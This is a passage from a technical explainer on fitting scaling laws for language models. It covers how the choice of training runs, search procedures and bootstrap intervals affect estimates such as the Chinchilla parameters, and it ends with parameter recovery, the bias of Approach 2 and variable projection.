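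The varied design predicted better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons and reduced the average error from 0.237 to 0.156. The collinear fits matched their own training data more closely, with an average *R*² (the share of variation that a formula accounts for) of 0.985 against 0.953, so a researcher who looked only at closeness of fit would have chosen the worse design.

The 1,500 comparisons are not all independent, because they come from 50 combinations of text collection, scaling law and training stage, each fitted 30 times to the same training runs from different random starts. The varied design had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations. Its advantage was smaller on held-out models that continued the collinear design's pattern, where the collinear design should do best. It won 72.1% of the time on those models and 98.7% of the time on the others.

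Ill-conditioning may not be the whole explanation either. The proof that a varied design predicts better covers only a comparison with a single ratio, but the experiment used twelve. When the researchers compared smaller designs with equal numbers of runs, the varied ones predicted better 68.5% of the time for the Chinchilla law. But when the collinear design had two or more ratios, the calculated uncertainty was rarely lower for the varied one, and the researchers acknowledge that uncertainty alone does not explain why the varied designs did better. For an older scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues, they attribute the collinear design's poor predictions to bias.

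The choice of training runs can greatly change the model size that a fit recommends. For models trained on Wikipedia, the fit to the collinear runs implied that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.36, while the fit to the varied runs implied 0.68. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 2.3 times as large under the first estimate and 4.8 times as large under the second. The second estimate is not obviously right, because its fit put the irreducible loss at zero, the lowest value allowed.

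These models are all tiny by current standards, share one architecture and training recipe, and were trained on English text. For evidence from larger models, the researchers reanalyzed ten public releases of training losses, some of which include models with more than 100 billion weights. Varied subsets of runs beat collinear subsets of equal size in only 47% of comparisons in the five releases of fully trained models, and in 50% across all ten. However, in those five, the collinear subset's relative error rose by 40% for each tenfold increase in the varied subset's advantage on a measure of how well its ratios are spread. Across all ten, the rise was 4%, with an interval from −10% to 21%. The mathematical case against using a single ratio is strong, but nobody has yet shown how much a varied design improves predictions for large models.

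### A check to run before training

Researchers can look for the problem before they pay for any runs. Kricheli and colleagues give a test that needs only the planned ratios and a rough value of β. For each ratio *k*, calculate *x* = *k*^(−β). The design passes if

$$\operatorname{Var}(x) \;\ge\; \frac{\left(1 + \overline{x^2}\right)^2}{100}$$

where the bar denotes an average over the ratios and 100 is the highest acceptable condition number. Take ratios of 20 and 400 with β = 0.28. The values of *x* are 0.432 and 0.187, their variance is 0.0151, and the threshold is 0.0123, so the design passes. Ratios of 20 and 100 fail, with a variance of 0.0061 against a threshold of 0.0128. A single ratio has no variance and always fails. The test assumes nearly equal exponents and can misjudge the condition number several-fold, so the researchers advise calculating the exact value for the planned runs.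 With the ten model sizes from their own experiment, the exact value for ratios of 20 and 100 is 80, which is acceptable after all.

They searched 206 candidate papers and found 24 designs they could test. Eleven passed and 13 failed, including three that used a single ratio. These counts depend on several choices. If the highest acceptable condition number were 10,000, nine of the ten failed designs with more than one ratio would pass. If every design used the same exponent, 0.28, then 14 would pass and 10 would fail.

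The test also depends on the choice of units, as the eigenvalues in the last section did. Ratios of 1 and 5 pass while ratios of 20 and 100 fail, yet with the same model sizes and noise both pairs determine *A* equally well, because multiplying every *D* by 20 only rescales *B*. Narrowly failing the test is therefore a weak reason to reject a design, and the expected uncertainty of *A* and *B* is a better guide.

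A failed test means that the runs may not determine how much of the loss is due to model size and how much to data. It casts doubt on the separate exponents, budget advice based on them, and predictions for untried ratios of data to size. For example, the developers of the MiniCPM language models concluded that training should use 192 tokens per weight, based on runs that used 10 to 60.

But such predictions can be accurate even after a failed test. The OLMo ladder, a set of small models built to forecast larger ones, used ratios from 20 to 200 and fails the test, yet its forecasts for two models at ratios of 385 and 571 came within 7% of their measured losses on evaluation tasks.

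Runs can pass this check and still give the wrong fitted values. The original Chinchilla runs pass easily, yet the replication *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted a digitized copy of their data and obtained a β of 0.37 instead of 0.285. The formula may also be wrong, and no choice of runs can fix that. Flexible regressions that Barkeshli and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla data had almost half the average squared error of the Chinchilla formula on held-out runs.

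### Narrow ranges of size and data

Even if a study varies the ratios, it may cover too narrow a range of each quantity. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026), which applies the Chinchilla formula to a model of biological cells, points out that a narrow range of *D* leaves the data term too flat to determine β.

Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, which compares five optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. They trained models with 50 million to 1.5 billion weights at ratios of 30, 50, 100 and 200, and fitted a separate Chinchilla law for each optimizer. To see how stable the parameters were, they repeated each fit many times, leaving out a different run each time.

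The parameters were very unstable. *A* was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612 for AdamW, the standard optimizer, and 449 with a standard deviation of 541 for Scion, a newer one. Both fitted laws predict a loss of about 2.6 for a model with 300 million weights and 30 billion training tokens, although their values of α, 0.49 for AdamW and 0.34 for Scion, seem to show that AdamW gains much more from larger models.

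When Volkova and colleagues plotted the refitted values, *A* and α lay along a curve on which *A*/*N*^α stays constant. *A* and α compensated for each other, as they did in the last section's example, and here *B* and β did too. This differs from the confusion between *A* and *B* on a single line. Separating *A* from α requires a wider range of model sizes, and separating *B* from β requires a wider range of dataset sizes.

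The researchers addressed this by fitting all five parameters to the AdamW runs and keeping them for every optimizer. For each of the other optimizers, they adjusted only two numbers, which multiply *N* and *D*. This cut the error by more than half when they fitted to models with fewer than 1 billion weights and predicted the losses of the 1.5-billion-weight models.

The new numbers are easier to interpret, but they can differ between model families for the same optimizer. The multiplier on data for Muon, another recent optimizer, was 2.08 in one family and 1.41 in another with a different architecture and dataset. Both values also depend on the AdamW parameters, which are as uncertain as before. Volkova and colleagues therefore limit their interpretation to the range of sizes and data they tested.

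### Spread the ratios or claim less

To learn how model size and data each affect the loss, researchers have to vary the two independently. Kricheli and colleagues recommend using two widely spaced ratios of training tokens to weights, with half the runs at each and the same broad range of model sizes at both. Their worked example has ten models at 20 tokens per weight and ten at 400, all between 10 million and 1 billion weights. Adding a ratio in between barely improves the precision of *A* and *B*, but it can show the researcher if the formula has the wrong shape.

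A model trained at 400 tokens per weight takes 20 times as much compute as one of the same size trained at 20. Ratios of 1 and 20 have the same spread as ratios of 20 and 400 but take a twentieth of the compute. They would determine *A* equally well if the law also holds for models trained on so little text, which is a big assumption.

Kricheli and colleagues show that *A* and *B* cannot be separated if *N*^(−α) and *D*^(−β) stay in fixed proportion across the runs, even when every run has a different ratio of *D* to *N*. The condition for the best use of compute, given earlier, keeps them in fixed proportion. A researcher who trains every model at its compute-optimal size therefore cannot separate *A* from *B*, even if the exponents are different and known. To separate them, the researcher needs some runs that use compute inefficiently.

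When all the existing runs share one ratio of data to size, it is better to report the merged law, which has a single coefficient for size and data together. This coefficient can be used to forecast the results of larger models at the same ratio, but not to determine how much size or data contributed. In one calculation by Kricheli and colleagues, the confidence interval for *A* in the full law was roughly 10,000 times as wide as the interval for the merged coefficient. Predictions can also suffer, as they did for the DataDecide project, which trained all its models at 100 tokens per weight. A five-parameter law in size and data had an average error of 231% on the project's 1-billion-weight models, compared with 6.5% for a simpler law based on compute.

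A researcher who only wants forecasts doesn't need to separate the effects of model size and training data. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to predict how often models solve mathematics problems. The first uses training compute, the second uses size and data separately, and the third uses the probability that a model assigns to reference solutions. They fitted each law to models from the Pythia family (14 million to 12 billion weights) that were trained with less compute, then predicted the success rate of the one trained with the most.

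All three laws predicted about equally well, although the law with separate terms for size and data fitted the models trained with less compute more closely than the compute law did. The laws differed more in how stable their parameters were. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the parameters of the compute law and the law with separate terms became stable only when the fit included models within a factor of roughly 30 to 300 of the target's compute. The parameters of the law based on reference solutions were already stable when the largest model in the fit had used about 100,000 times less compute than the target. But on MATH, a harder set, the exponent in the compute law was stable over a wider range than the exponent in the law based on reference solutions.

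Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that the compute law follows from the law with separate terms if every model divides its compute optimally. The compute exponent is then 1/(1/α + 1/β), where α and β are the exponents for size and data. If α is 0.34 and β is 0.28, the compute exponent is 0.15, but many other pairs give the same result, so a researcher cannot recover α and β from it. The compute exponent also depends on how developers divided their compute. If they keep the ratio of data to size fixed, it approaches half of the smaller of α and β, here 0.14. The law based on reference solutions avoids this dependence, but using it requires measurements from a trained model, so it cannot help a developer choose between more weights and more text before training.

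## Did the fitting procedure find the best fit, and can its error bars be believed?

Fitted parameters can be wrong even when the training runs are well chosen. No equation directly gives the best-fitting values for the Chinchilla law, so researchers search for them with software, and the search can stop at values that aren't the best fit. This happened with the original Chinchilla estimates, and it made both the parameters and their error bars unreliable.

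### The usual procedure

Many studies copy the procedure that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues used in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced the law. They had trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights, and they fitted the losses as follows:

1. For each run, take the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the observed loss. A residual of 0.01 means that the prediction is about 1% too high.
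2. Turn each residual *z* into a penalty with the Huber function below, and add up the penalties. (The total is called the misfit here, to keep it apart from the language model's own loss.)
3. Lay out a grid of starting values, with five each for α, β and log *E* and six each for log *A* and log *B*. That makes 4,500 starting points.
4. From each starting point, run L-BFGS, an algorithm that moves downhill step by step until further steps barely help. Keep the lowest misfit found.
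5. Repeat the fit on resampled data to get an interval. Hoffmann and colleagues drew 80% of the runs 100 times and reported the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

The Huber function is

$$H(z) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 & \text{if } |z| \le \delta \\ \delta\left(|z| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The Huber loss squares small residuals, as least squares does, but its penalty for large ones grows only linearly. With δ = 0.001, a residual of 0.1 adds about ten times as much to the loss as one of 0.01. Under least squares it would add a hundred times as much, and a few odd runs could dominate the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues found that larger values of δ made the law follow the small runs too closely and predict large held-out runs poorly. *Skaling* (2026) instead sets δ to 0.05 and replaces the fixed grid with basin-hopping, which makes random jumps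 between local minima.

The many starting points guard against local minima, but they do not guarantee that any search reaches the best fit. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) attributes this to the curvature of the misfit, which can differ by twelve orders of magnitude between directions. The search quickly settles the exponents, where the slope is steep, but often meets its stopping rule before *A* and *B* have settled, because the slope in their direction is almost flat. These flat directions are the sloppy directions from earlier sections. Starting from previously published values, another common practice, is risky for the same reason. A search that stops early will return something close to those values and appear to confirm them.

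### The Chinchilla replication

In the original paper, the fitted law disagreed with two simpler methods, a clue that something was wrong. Those methods found the best model size by comparing training runs at equal compute. For a model with 67 billion weights, they put the best number of training tokens at 1.5 and 1.7 trillion, while the fitted law put it at 4.1 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion.

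In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI tried to repeat the fit. DeepMind had not released the losses as a table, so they recovered them from a figure in DeepMind's paper. The file stored the figure as drawing instructions that gave each point's position, which encoded model size and compute, and its color, which encoded the loss. The color scale had only 256 shades, so they could read each loss only to within about 0.01. They dropped five runs that had fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight and unusually high losses, which left 240 runs.

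Reading data from a figure also introduces errors. The vertical axis had no tick marks, so the researchers inferred its scale from the position of the labels. Shape of Code's *chinchilla scaling a replication using the pdf* (2024) found a small mistake in that step. Correcting it raised *A* from 514 to 549 in an early version of the results and hardly changed anything else.

The refitted law differs from the original mainly in its floor and its data term:

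| Parameter | Original estimate | Refitted estimate | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| *A* | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| *B* | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| β/(α + β) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

For a model with 1 billion weights and 10 billion training tokens, both laws predict a loss of 2.63. The refitted floor is 0.124 higher and the refitted data term is 0.123 lower, so the two differences nearly cancel. A plot of the two curves near such runs would not reveal a problem.

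Besiroglu and colleagues traced the poor fit to two causes, the simpler of which is rounding. The original paper printed β as 0.28, but comments in its source file gave 0.2849. Because the formula raises *D* to this power, the rounded exponent makes the data term 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. On the 240 points, the log-likelihood was 562 for the rounded values, 838 for the unrounded ones and 880 for the refit, so rounding explains most of the gap.

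The remaining gap of 42 would have a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶ if the unrounded values were correct, assuming that the reconstructed data and the noise model are sound. The original researchers confirmed that the gap arose because they had minimized the average penalty per run instead of the sum.

Averaging the misfit over runs instead of summing it can make the search stop before it reaches the minimum, even though the minimum stays in the same place. Suppose the software stops when a step lowers the misfit by less than two billionths. With 400 runs, a step that lowers the sum by 400 billionths lowers the average by only one billionth, so the software would stop if it were minimizing the average but continue if it were minimizing the sum.

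The error changed the recommended ratio of training data to model size. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the original law implies about 70 tokens per weight and their own fit about 20, which agrees with the simpler methods and with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla. The higher figure also depends on how the exponents are rounded. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the original law gives about 59 tokens per weight with exponents rounded to four decimals and about 93 with two.

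By then, other researchers had used the faulty values in their own work. Epoch AI's summary of *Chinchilla Scaling* lists several examples: studies of the trade-off between training and inference compute, an estimate of carbon emissions, some of Epoch's own work, and a well-known essay by nostalgebraist on whether developers were running out of training text.

### Why *B* is uncertain and the allocation exponent is not

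The refit is better than the original, but it does not determine every parameter well. The standard error is 62% of the estimate for *B* but only about 4% for the allocation exponent β/(α + β), which sets how fast the best model size grows with compute.

*B* is so uncertain because it is the amount that limited data would add to the loss of a model trained on a single token, and estimating it means extrapolating from runs that used billions. At 10 billion tokens, raising β by 0.02 leaves the data term unchanged if *B* also rises by 58%. The allocation exponent does not contain *B*, so this uncertainty does not affect it. But when *B* is quoted as a property of language models or compared between two studies, differences in its value mostly reflect small differences in β.

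Even the allocation exponent depends on which runs are included in the fit. When Besiroglu and colleagues kept the five runs they had dropped, *B* became 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650, and β rose from 0.37 to 0.45. Their table still gives the allocation exponent as 0.512, but the α and β in the same table imply 0.57. The formula seems to fit runs with very little data poorly, which is a good reason to leave them out. But the standard error of 0.02 does not account for uncertainty about that choice.

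### Error bars from a search that hardly moved

Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the allocation exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018 from 4,000 bootstrap fits, which implies an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, fifty times the width of the original. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the original would require 50² = 2,500 times as many training runs, or 600,000 instead of 240.

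A reader could have doubted the interval without any new analysis, because it excludes 0.4565, the value that the study's own unrounded exponents imply. The resampling scheme can't explain why the interval was so narrow. Drawing 80% of the runs without replacement would make an interval about half as wide as it should be, and this one was a fiftieth of the proper width.

According to the original paper, averaging was again the cause. The search also stopped early on each resampled dataset, so the parameters barely moved from their starting values and the interval reflected the stopping rule more than the data.

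Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, checked the correction with a different figure from the same paper, which shows loss by position instead of color. They recovered 115 runs, refitted each resampled dataset independently, and obtained an interval about 0.045 wide around an exponent of 0.50. Errors in reading the colors are therefore unlikely to have caused the wide interval.

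Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow interval when they started the search on each resampled dataset from the best fit to the full data, a common shortcut called a warm start. They offer this as an innocent explanation of the original result.

A warm start should not narrow an interval on its own. Each resampled dataset has its own best fit, and a search that continues until it reaches the minimum will normally find that fit from a nearby starting point. Besiroglu and colleagues used no grid of starting points for their bootstrap fits and still got a wide interval, because their algorithm came very close to the minimum. The two explanations are compatible, since averaging explains why the searches stopped early and a warm start would explain why they all stopped in nearly the same place. Sun and Xiao show that a warm start can produce such a narrow interval, but not that Hoffmann and colleagues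 used one. Hoffmann and colleagues' own account is better evidence of what happened, since they could inspect their code.

Researchers can test for this problem with little computation by refitting some of the resampled datasets from several distant starting points, using a much stricter stopping rule. If the interval widens, the original interval was too narrow.

A bootstrap can also mislead when every search succeeds. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a curve with a floor, a coefficient and an exponent to six dataset sizes, with three training runs at each. The search is unlikely to fail, because it tries 400 values of the floor, solves for the other two parameters exactly at each one, and keeps the best fit. To compute the interval, the researchers resample both the sizes and the random seeds of the runs 1,000 times. But with only six sizes, about a quarter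 of the resampled datasets contain at most three different sizes, which a three-parameter curve can usually match exactly. About 2% contain only one or two, so many curves fit equally well and the result depends on the software. The 95% interval can therefore reflect how few sizes some resampled datasets contain, as well as the noise in the runs.

### Proving that a fit is close to the best

The usual procedure returns the best fit it found but doesn't show how much better another fit could be. Mlodozeniec and Frei solve this with branch and bound, which rules out whole regions of parameter values at once.

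In the three-size example from an earlier section, the observed loss at 10⁸ weights was 2.561. Any curve whose floor is between 1.5 and 1.6 and whose loss at 10⁸ weights is 0.3 to 0.4 above that floor predicts a loss of at most 2.0 at that size. It therefore misses the observed loss by at least 0.561, whatever its exponent. If the search has already found a curve whose total misfit is smaller than the misfit from this one error, it can discard every curve in this region.

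The full method divides the parameter space into boxes and uses all the observations to bound the misfit in each one. Mlodozeniec and Frei first rewrite the law so that raising any parameter raises every prediction for the observed runs. Two opposite corners of a box then give the lowest and highest predictions for each run that are possible within the box. If an observed loss lies outside that range, every law in the box has an error of at least the distance to the range. Adding up the penalties for these minimum errors gives a lower bound on the misfit in the box. The algorithm discards boxes whose bound is worse than the best fit found so far and splits the others. It stops when the misfit of its best fit is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest remaining bound. This guarantees that the fit is within that tolerance of the best possible one, but only over the range of parameters chosen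 at the start, which Mlodozeniec and Frei made wider than the usual grid.

They applied this to four collections of training runs, including 123 Chinchilla runs and 133 from Meta's Llama 3, both recovered from figures. The usual procedure, which runs 3,125 searches using five starting values per parameter, gave fits with misfits between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. More starting points usually helped, but on the Llama 3 data a grid of 32 gave a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

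The percentages overstate the practical error in the fit because the lowest misfit is close to zero. All the standard fits were within 0.00001 of it, which corresponds to at most about one percentage point of extra error per run. Local minima may not be the only cause of the gap. Mlodozeniec and Frei average the misfit over runs and use the software's default stopping settings, the kind of setup that made the original Chinchilla fit stop too early. Using a sum or a stricter stopping rule might remove some of the gap, but they do not report that comparison.

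### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Laws that fit the data almost equally well can give very different forecasts. For each of the four collections, Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for laws that fit at least as well as the standard one. Among these, they found the laws that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest training compute, for models with 20 tokens per weight. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these two laws by a factor of 14 to 146. A developer who used only the standard fit would not see this uncertainty in the compute budget.

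These ranges mix two problems. Where the standard search found a poor fit, many laws fit at least as well, including some that a better search would have ruled out. The ranges generally narrowed as the grid became denser. However, Mlodozeniec and Frei found the extremes with a local search, which can miss more extreme laws, so the full ranges are at least as wide as those reported.

A better search does not always remove the ambiguity. To show this, they simulated ten losses with 2% noise. Two laws, both provably within 1% of the lowest misfit, differed by a factor of about 75 in the compute they implied at 300 times the training range. The example was designed to be ambiguous, because the simulated losses came from two power laws joined in the middle, while the fitted formula had a single power law and a floor. It proves that a forecast can remain very uncertain even after near-perfect optimization,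 but it does not show how often this happens with real training runs.

### Turning a set of good fits into a confidence interval

The range of forecasts from near-optimal fits, such as those within 1% of the lowest misfit, shouldn't be read as an error bar, because it has no stated rate of capturing the true value, as a 95% confidence interval does. The 1% cutoff doesn't depend on the amount of data or on how much losses vary between repeated runs.

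Suppose the misfit is a sum of squares and the noise is normal, with a size estimated from the residuals. With *n* runs, a misfit 1% above the minimum then lowers the log-likelihood by (*n*/2) ln 1.01, or about *n*/200. The profile-likelihood threshold for a 95% interval is a drop of 1.92.

| Number of runs | Drop in log-likelihood at 1% above the minimum | Compared with a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
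| 10 | 0.05 | Much too narrow |
| 100 | 0.5 | Too narrow |
| 386 | 1.92 | About right |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | Too wide |

By this calculation, the ten simulated losses would allow an even wider range of forecasts than the factor of 75. For the real collections, the reported ranges may instead be too wide, because they have 81 to 149 runs each and their tolerance was set by how far above the minimum the standard search happened to stop. With 100 runs, a fit 2% above the minimum lowers the log-likelihood by about 1, which is too little for the data to reject it, while a fit 180% above lowers it by about 51, which is enough to reject it decisively. The factors of 14 to 146 therefore don't correspond to a single confidence level.

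To get a confidence interval, a researcher needs a probability model for the noise, which turns the misfit into a likelihood. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained the log-likelihoods above by treating the Huber function as the negative logarithm of a probability distribution, with a scale parameter that they fit along with the others. The researcher can then use the prediction profile described earlier to find the highest and lowest forecasts within the 1.92 threshold. Branch and bound could guarantee that the search had not missed a law with a more extreme forecast.

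Testing the noise model still requires repeated training runs, but each observation in Mlodozeniec and Frei's collections comes from a single run, and they acknowledge that their analysis ignores the randomness between runs. They could certify each end of a forecast range in under a minute for a law with three parameters, but the five-parameter Chinchilla law exceeded their computing budget at the tolerances that real data require. Researchers still have to rely on local searches for that law, and the range those searches find is a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

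## Does the method recover parameters that are known in advance?

Even when a search finds the best-fitting parameter values, those values can be far from the true ones. Researchers cannot check their estimates directly, because nobody knows the true values behind real training runs. They can instead test their fitting method through parameter recovery, which means choosing the true values, simulating data from them, and seeing whether the method returns those values.

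### The procedure

Parameter recovery is standard in cognitive modelling, the branch of psychology that fits formulas to people's decisions. Wilson and Collins (2019) give a recipe in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. With a check on confidence intervals added, it goes as follows:

1. Choose the true values. They should cover the range that fits to real data have produced, or a wide range if there are no such fits yet.
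2. Simulate the actual experiment, with the same model sizes, the same number of runs and the same amount of noise.
3. Fit the simulated data with the code and settings intended for the real data.
4. Repeat this many times, for several sets of true values.
5. Report the bias (the average error), the spread of the estimates, the coverage (how often the 95% intervals contain the true value) and the correlations between the estimates of different parameters.

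The scaling law with three model sizes from an earlier section has a true exponent of 0.35. If losses vary by 0.01 between repeated runs, the recovered exponents average almost exactly 0.35, but about 95% of them fall anywhere from 0.14 to 0.56. The method has almost no bias, yet a single experiment could easily give a useless answer. The researcher can discover this and test remedies before training any models. For example, averaging 16 runs at each size would narrow the range to about 0.30 to 0.40.

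In this example, the recovered floor and exponent are also correlated across the simulations, although their true values never change. Wilson and Collins advise researchers to report such correlations, because readers may otherwise mistake a correlation between values fitted to real data for a real relationship between the parameters.

*Duplication-divergence inspired model for growing scientific collaboration networks* (2026), a paper from another field, reports coverage well. The researchers simulated 100 datasets from each of four sets of true parameter values, only one of which was their best fit to real data, and estimated five parameters from each dataset. In 18 of the 20 combinations of parameter and set, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 93% to 100% of the datasets. They also reported the method's weaknesses, such as a tendency to underestimate one parameter by about 0.03.

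### Response times

Recovery tests can show that an experiment is too easy to measure what the researcher wants. The diffusion decision model describes quick choices between two options. It assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence at some average speed, called the drift rate, until the evidence reaches a threshold. Psychologists interpret a high threshold as caution.

Lüken, Heathcote and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter identifiability in evidence-accumulation models*, tested how well this model's parameters can be recovered when people make few errors. They drew true values from fits to 17 published experiments and simulated 100 datasets for each error rate. They later excluded some datasets with unusually large values. The table gives the correlation between true and estimated values.

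| Trials per dataset | Error rate | Threshold | Drift rate | Drift rate divided by threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0% | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| 150 | 5% | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 150 | 15% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 1,200 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 1,200 | 5% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

When there are almost no errors, only the response times constrain the fit, and a fast drift toward a distant threshold takes about as long as a slow drift toward a near one. The data then determine the ratio of threshold distance to drift rate but not the two values separately, and the method overestimates both. Lüken and colleagues recommend tasks with error rates of 15% to 35% when there are few trials and 5% to 35% when there are many.

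They also simulated two richer experiments. In one, people were told to favor speed in some trials and accuracy in others. This changed only the threshold in the simulation, and it reduced the bias. The other experiment varied the difficulty of the task, which did not reduce the bias.

### Model recovery

Parameter recovery assumes that the researcher already has the right formula. When there are several candidates, model recovery tests whether the formula that generated the data can be identified. The researcher simulates data from each formula, fits every formula to every dataset, and counts how often each one fits best, usually by a score that penalizes extra parameters.

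Wilson and Collins did this with five formulas for how people choose between two slot machines. When the simulated choices were noisy, the most complex formula won on only 30% of the datasets it had generated, while the simplest, random button-pressing, won on all the datasets it had generated. But a win for random pressing was weak evidence that it had generated the data, because noisy choices from the other formulas often looked random too. If all five formulas were equally likely at the start, a dataset on which random pressing won had only a 54% chance of having come from it. When the most complex formula won, the corresponding chance was 97%. Researchers with real data need this kind of probability because they know which formula won but not which one is true.

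The results of a recovery test depend on which parameter values are simulated. *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*, a study of learning, compared seven formulas using 7,000 simulated datasets and 49,000 fits. For several parameters, the study excluded the 10% of sampled values closest to zero, because a complex formula with such a value behaves like a simpler one. This is sensible for testing whether the method works when the formulas behave differently, but the resulting success rates do not apply to participants whose true values are near zero.

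### A bias that appears without noise

In the study of scaling laws, recovery tests have exposed a flaw in one of the most widely used fitting methods. It is one of the two simpler methods in the original Chinchilla paper. Meta, DeepSeek and other developers have since used this method, known as Approach 2, which works like this:

1. Fix a compute budget and train models of several sizes, each on as much text as the budget allows.
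2. Plot loss against the logarithm of model size. The curve is U-shaped, because the smallest models have too few weights and the largest see too little text.
3. Fit a parabola to the curve and take its lowest point as the best model size for that budget.
4. Repeat for other budgets, then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the best size, or of the best number of tokens, against the logarithm of compute. The slope is the allocation exponent, and the intercept sets the overall level.

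*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* tests this method on noise-free losses calculated from known scaling laws. The simulated experiments use five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ operations, with 15 model sizes at each. When the exponents for model size and data are both 0.31, Approach 2 recovers the slope and the intercept with errors far below a billionth of a percent.

When the exponents differ, the lowest point of the parabola is in the wrong place. To see why, let *N*\* be the best model size for a budget and *w* the natural logarithm of *N*/*N*\*. Near the best size, the Chinchilla law gives

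$$L(w) = L(0) + K\left[\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\,w^2 - \frac{\alpha^2-\beta^2}{6}\,w^3 + \dots\right]$$

where *K* is positive and depends on the budget. The cubic term makes one arm of the U steeper than the other, and it vanishes only if α = β. A parabola has two identical arms, so the fit compensates by moving its lowest point toward the shallower one.

The next table shows this for the original Chinchilla estimates and a budget of 10²¹ operations, with five model sizes.

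| Size relative to the best | Weights | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 114 million | 1,466 billion | 2.592 |
| 1/4 | 455 million | 366 billion | 2.390 |
| 1 | 1.82 billion | 92 billion | 2.329 |
| 4 | 7.28 billion | 23 billion | 2.387 |
| 16 | 29.1 billion | 5.7 billion | 2.564 |

The loss rises by 0.263 on the left and 0.235 on the right. A parabola fitted to these five exact losses has its lowest point at 1.94 billion weights, which is 7% too high, so the number of tokens it implies is 6% too low.

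With many evenly spaced sizes between 1/*k* and *k* times the best one, the shift in *w* is roughly (α − β)(ln *k*)²/10. It grows with the gap between the exponents and with the width of the range, but it does not depend on the budget. The slope of the final line is therefore still correct and the whole error goes into the intercept. The study gives these errors in the recommended number of tokens at 10²⁴ operations:

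| Range of sizes around the best | α = β = 0.31 | α = 0.34, β = 0.28 (Chinchilla) | α = 0.465, β = 0.155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 2 times | 0% | −0.3% | −1.7% |
| 1/4 to 4 times | 0% | −1.3% | −6.5% |
| 1/8 to 8 times | 0% | −2.9% | −13.9% |
| 1/16 to 16 times | 0% | −5.1% | −23.1% |

For the Chinchilla law, the study also reports the errors as 0.3% of the intercept for the narrowest range and 4.1% for the widest. Because the intercept is a logarithm, those percentages depend on the units, so the errors in tokens are easier to interpret.

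These simulations center each range on the best size, which real researchers do not know in advance. The slope is still correct if the center is wrong by the same factor at every budget, but if that factor changes as budgets grow, the slope is wrong too, and the error grows the further the fit is extrapolated. In the worst case the researchers tried, the recommendation was 35% too high.

Errors from the two sources can also cancel. For the Chinchilla law, using the widest range and centering it at three times the best number of tokens gave a final error of only 0.2%. A recovery test that used only this design would have made Approach 2 look nearly perfect.

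### What the bias costs

The researchers also applied their analysis to the published runs behind Llama 3. They estimate that at Llama 3's training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, Approach 2 would recommend a model with too few weights and waste 6.5% of the compute. They estimate that the wasted compute would cost $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from about $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

Unequal exponents alone probably do not explain a waste of 6.5% of the compute. The U-shaped loss curve is almost flat near its lowest point, so in the five-size example the mistake raises the loss by about 0.0001 and wastes about 0.1% of the compute. With exponents like Chinchilla's, a developer would have to make the model more than a third too small to waste 6.5%.

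Poorly placed runs are a more likely cause, and the results of filtering the data support this. For the original Chinchilla runs, the corresponding estimate of waste fell from 37.9% to 12.5% after the researchers removed runs far to one side of the lowest point and budgets whose curves bent too little to locate that point. Because the true answer is unknown for real runs, the researchers measured waste against a direct fit of the Chinchilla law. The accuracy of these figures therefore depends on both that fit and the law itself.

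### Variable projection

The study's proposed remedy is to fit the whole law in a way that makes the search much easier. Once α and β have fixed values, the Chinchilla law is an ordinary linear regression:

$$L = E + A\,x_1 + B\,x_2, \qquad x_1 = N^{-\alpha}, \quad x_2 = D^{-\beta}$$

Least squares gives the best *E*, *A* and *B* exactly for any given α and β, so the software only has to search over α and β. It tries a grid of pairs, solves the regression for each, and refines the best pair with a local search. This is variable projection, which *Non-Asymptotic Confidence Regions for Separable Nonlinear Models* (2026) describes as a well-known approach to problems that are linear in some parameters and nonlinear in others.

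A grid of 1,024 starting points can cover 32 values each of α and β, but only four values of each parameter if all five must be searched. Variable projection also removes the nearly flat directions in which ordinary searches stop too early. In one example, it reduced the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue from about 350 billion to 11. On noise-free data, the method recovered all five parameters to within about a ten-millionth of a percent.

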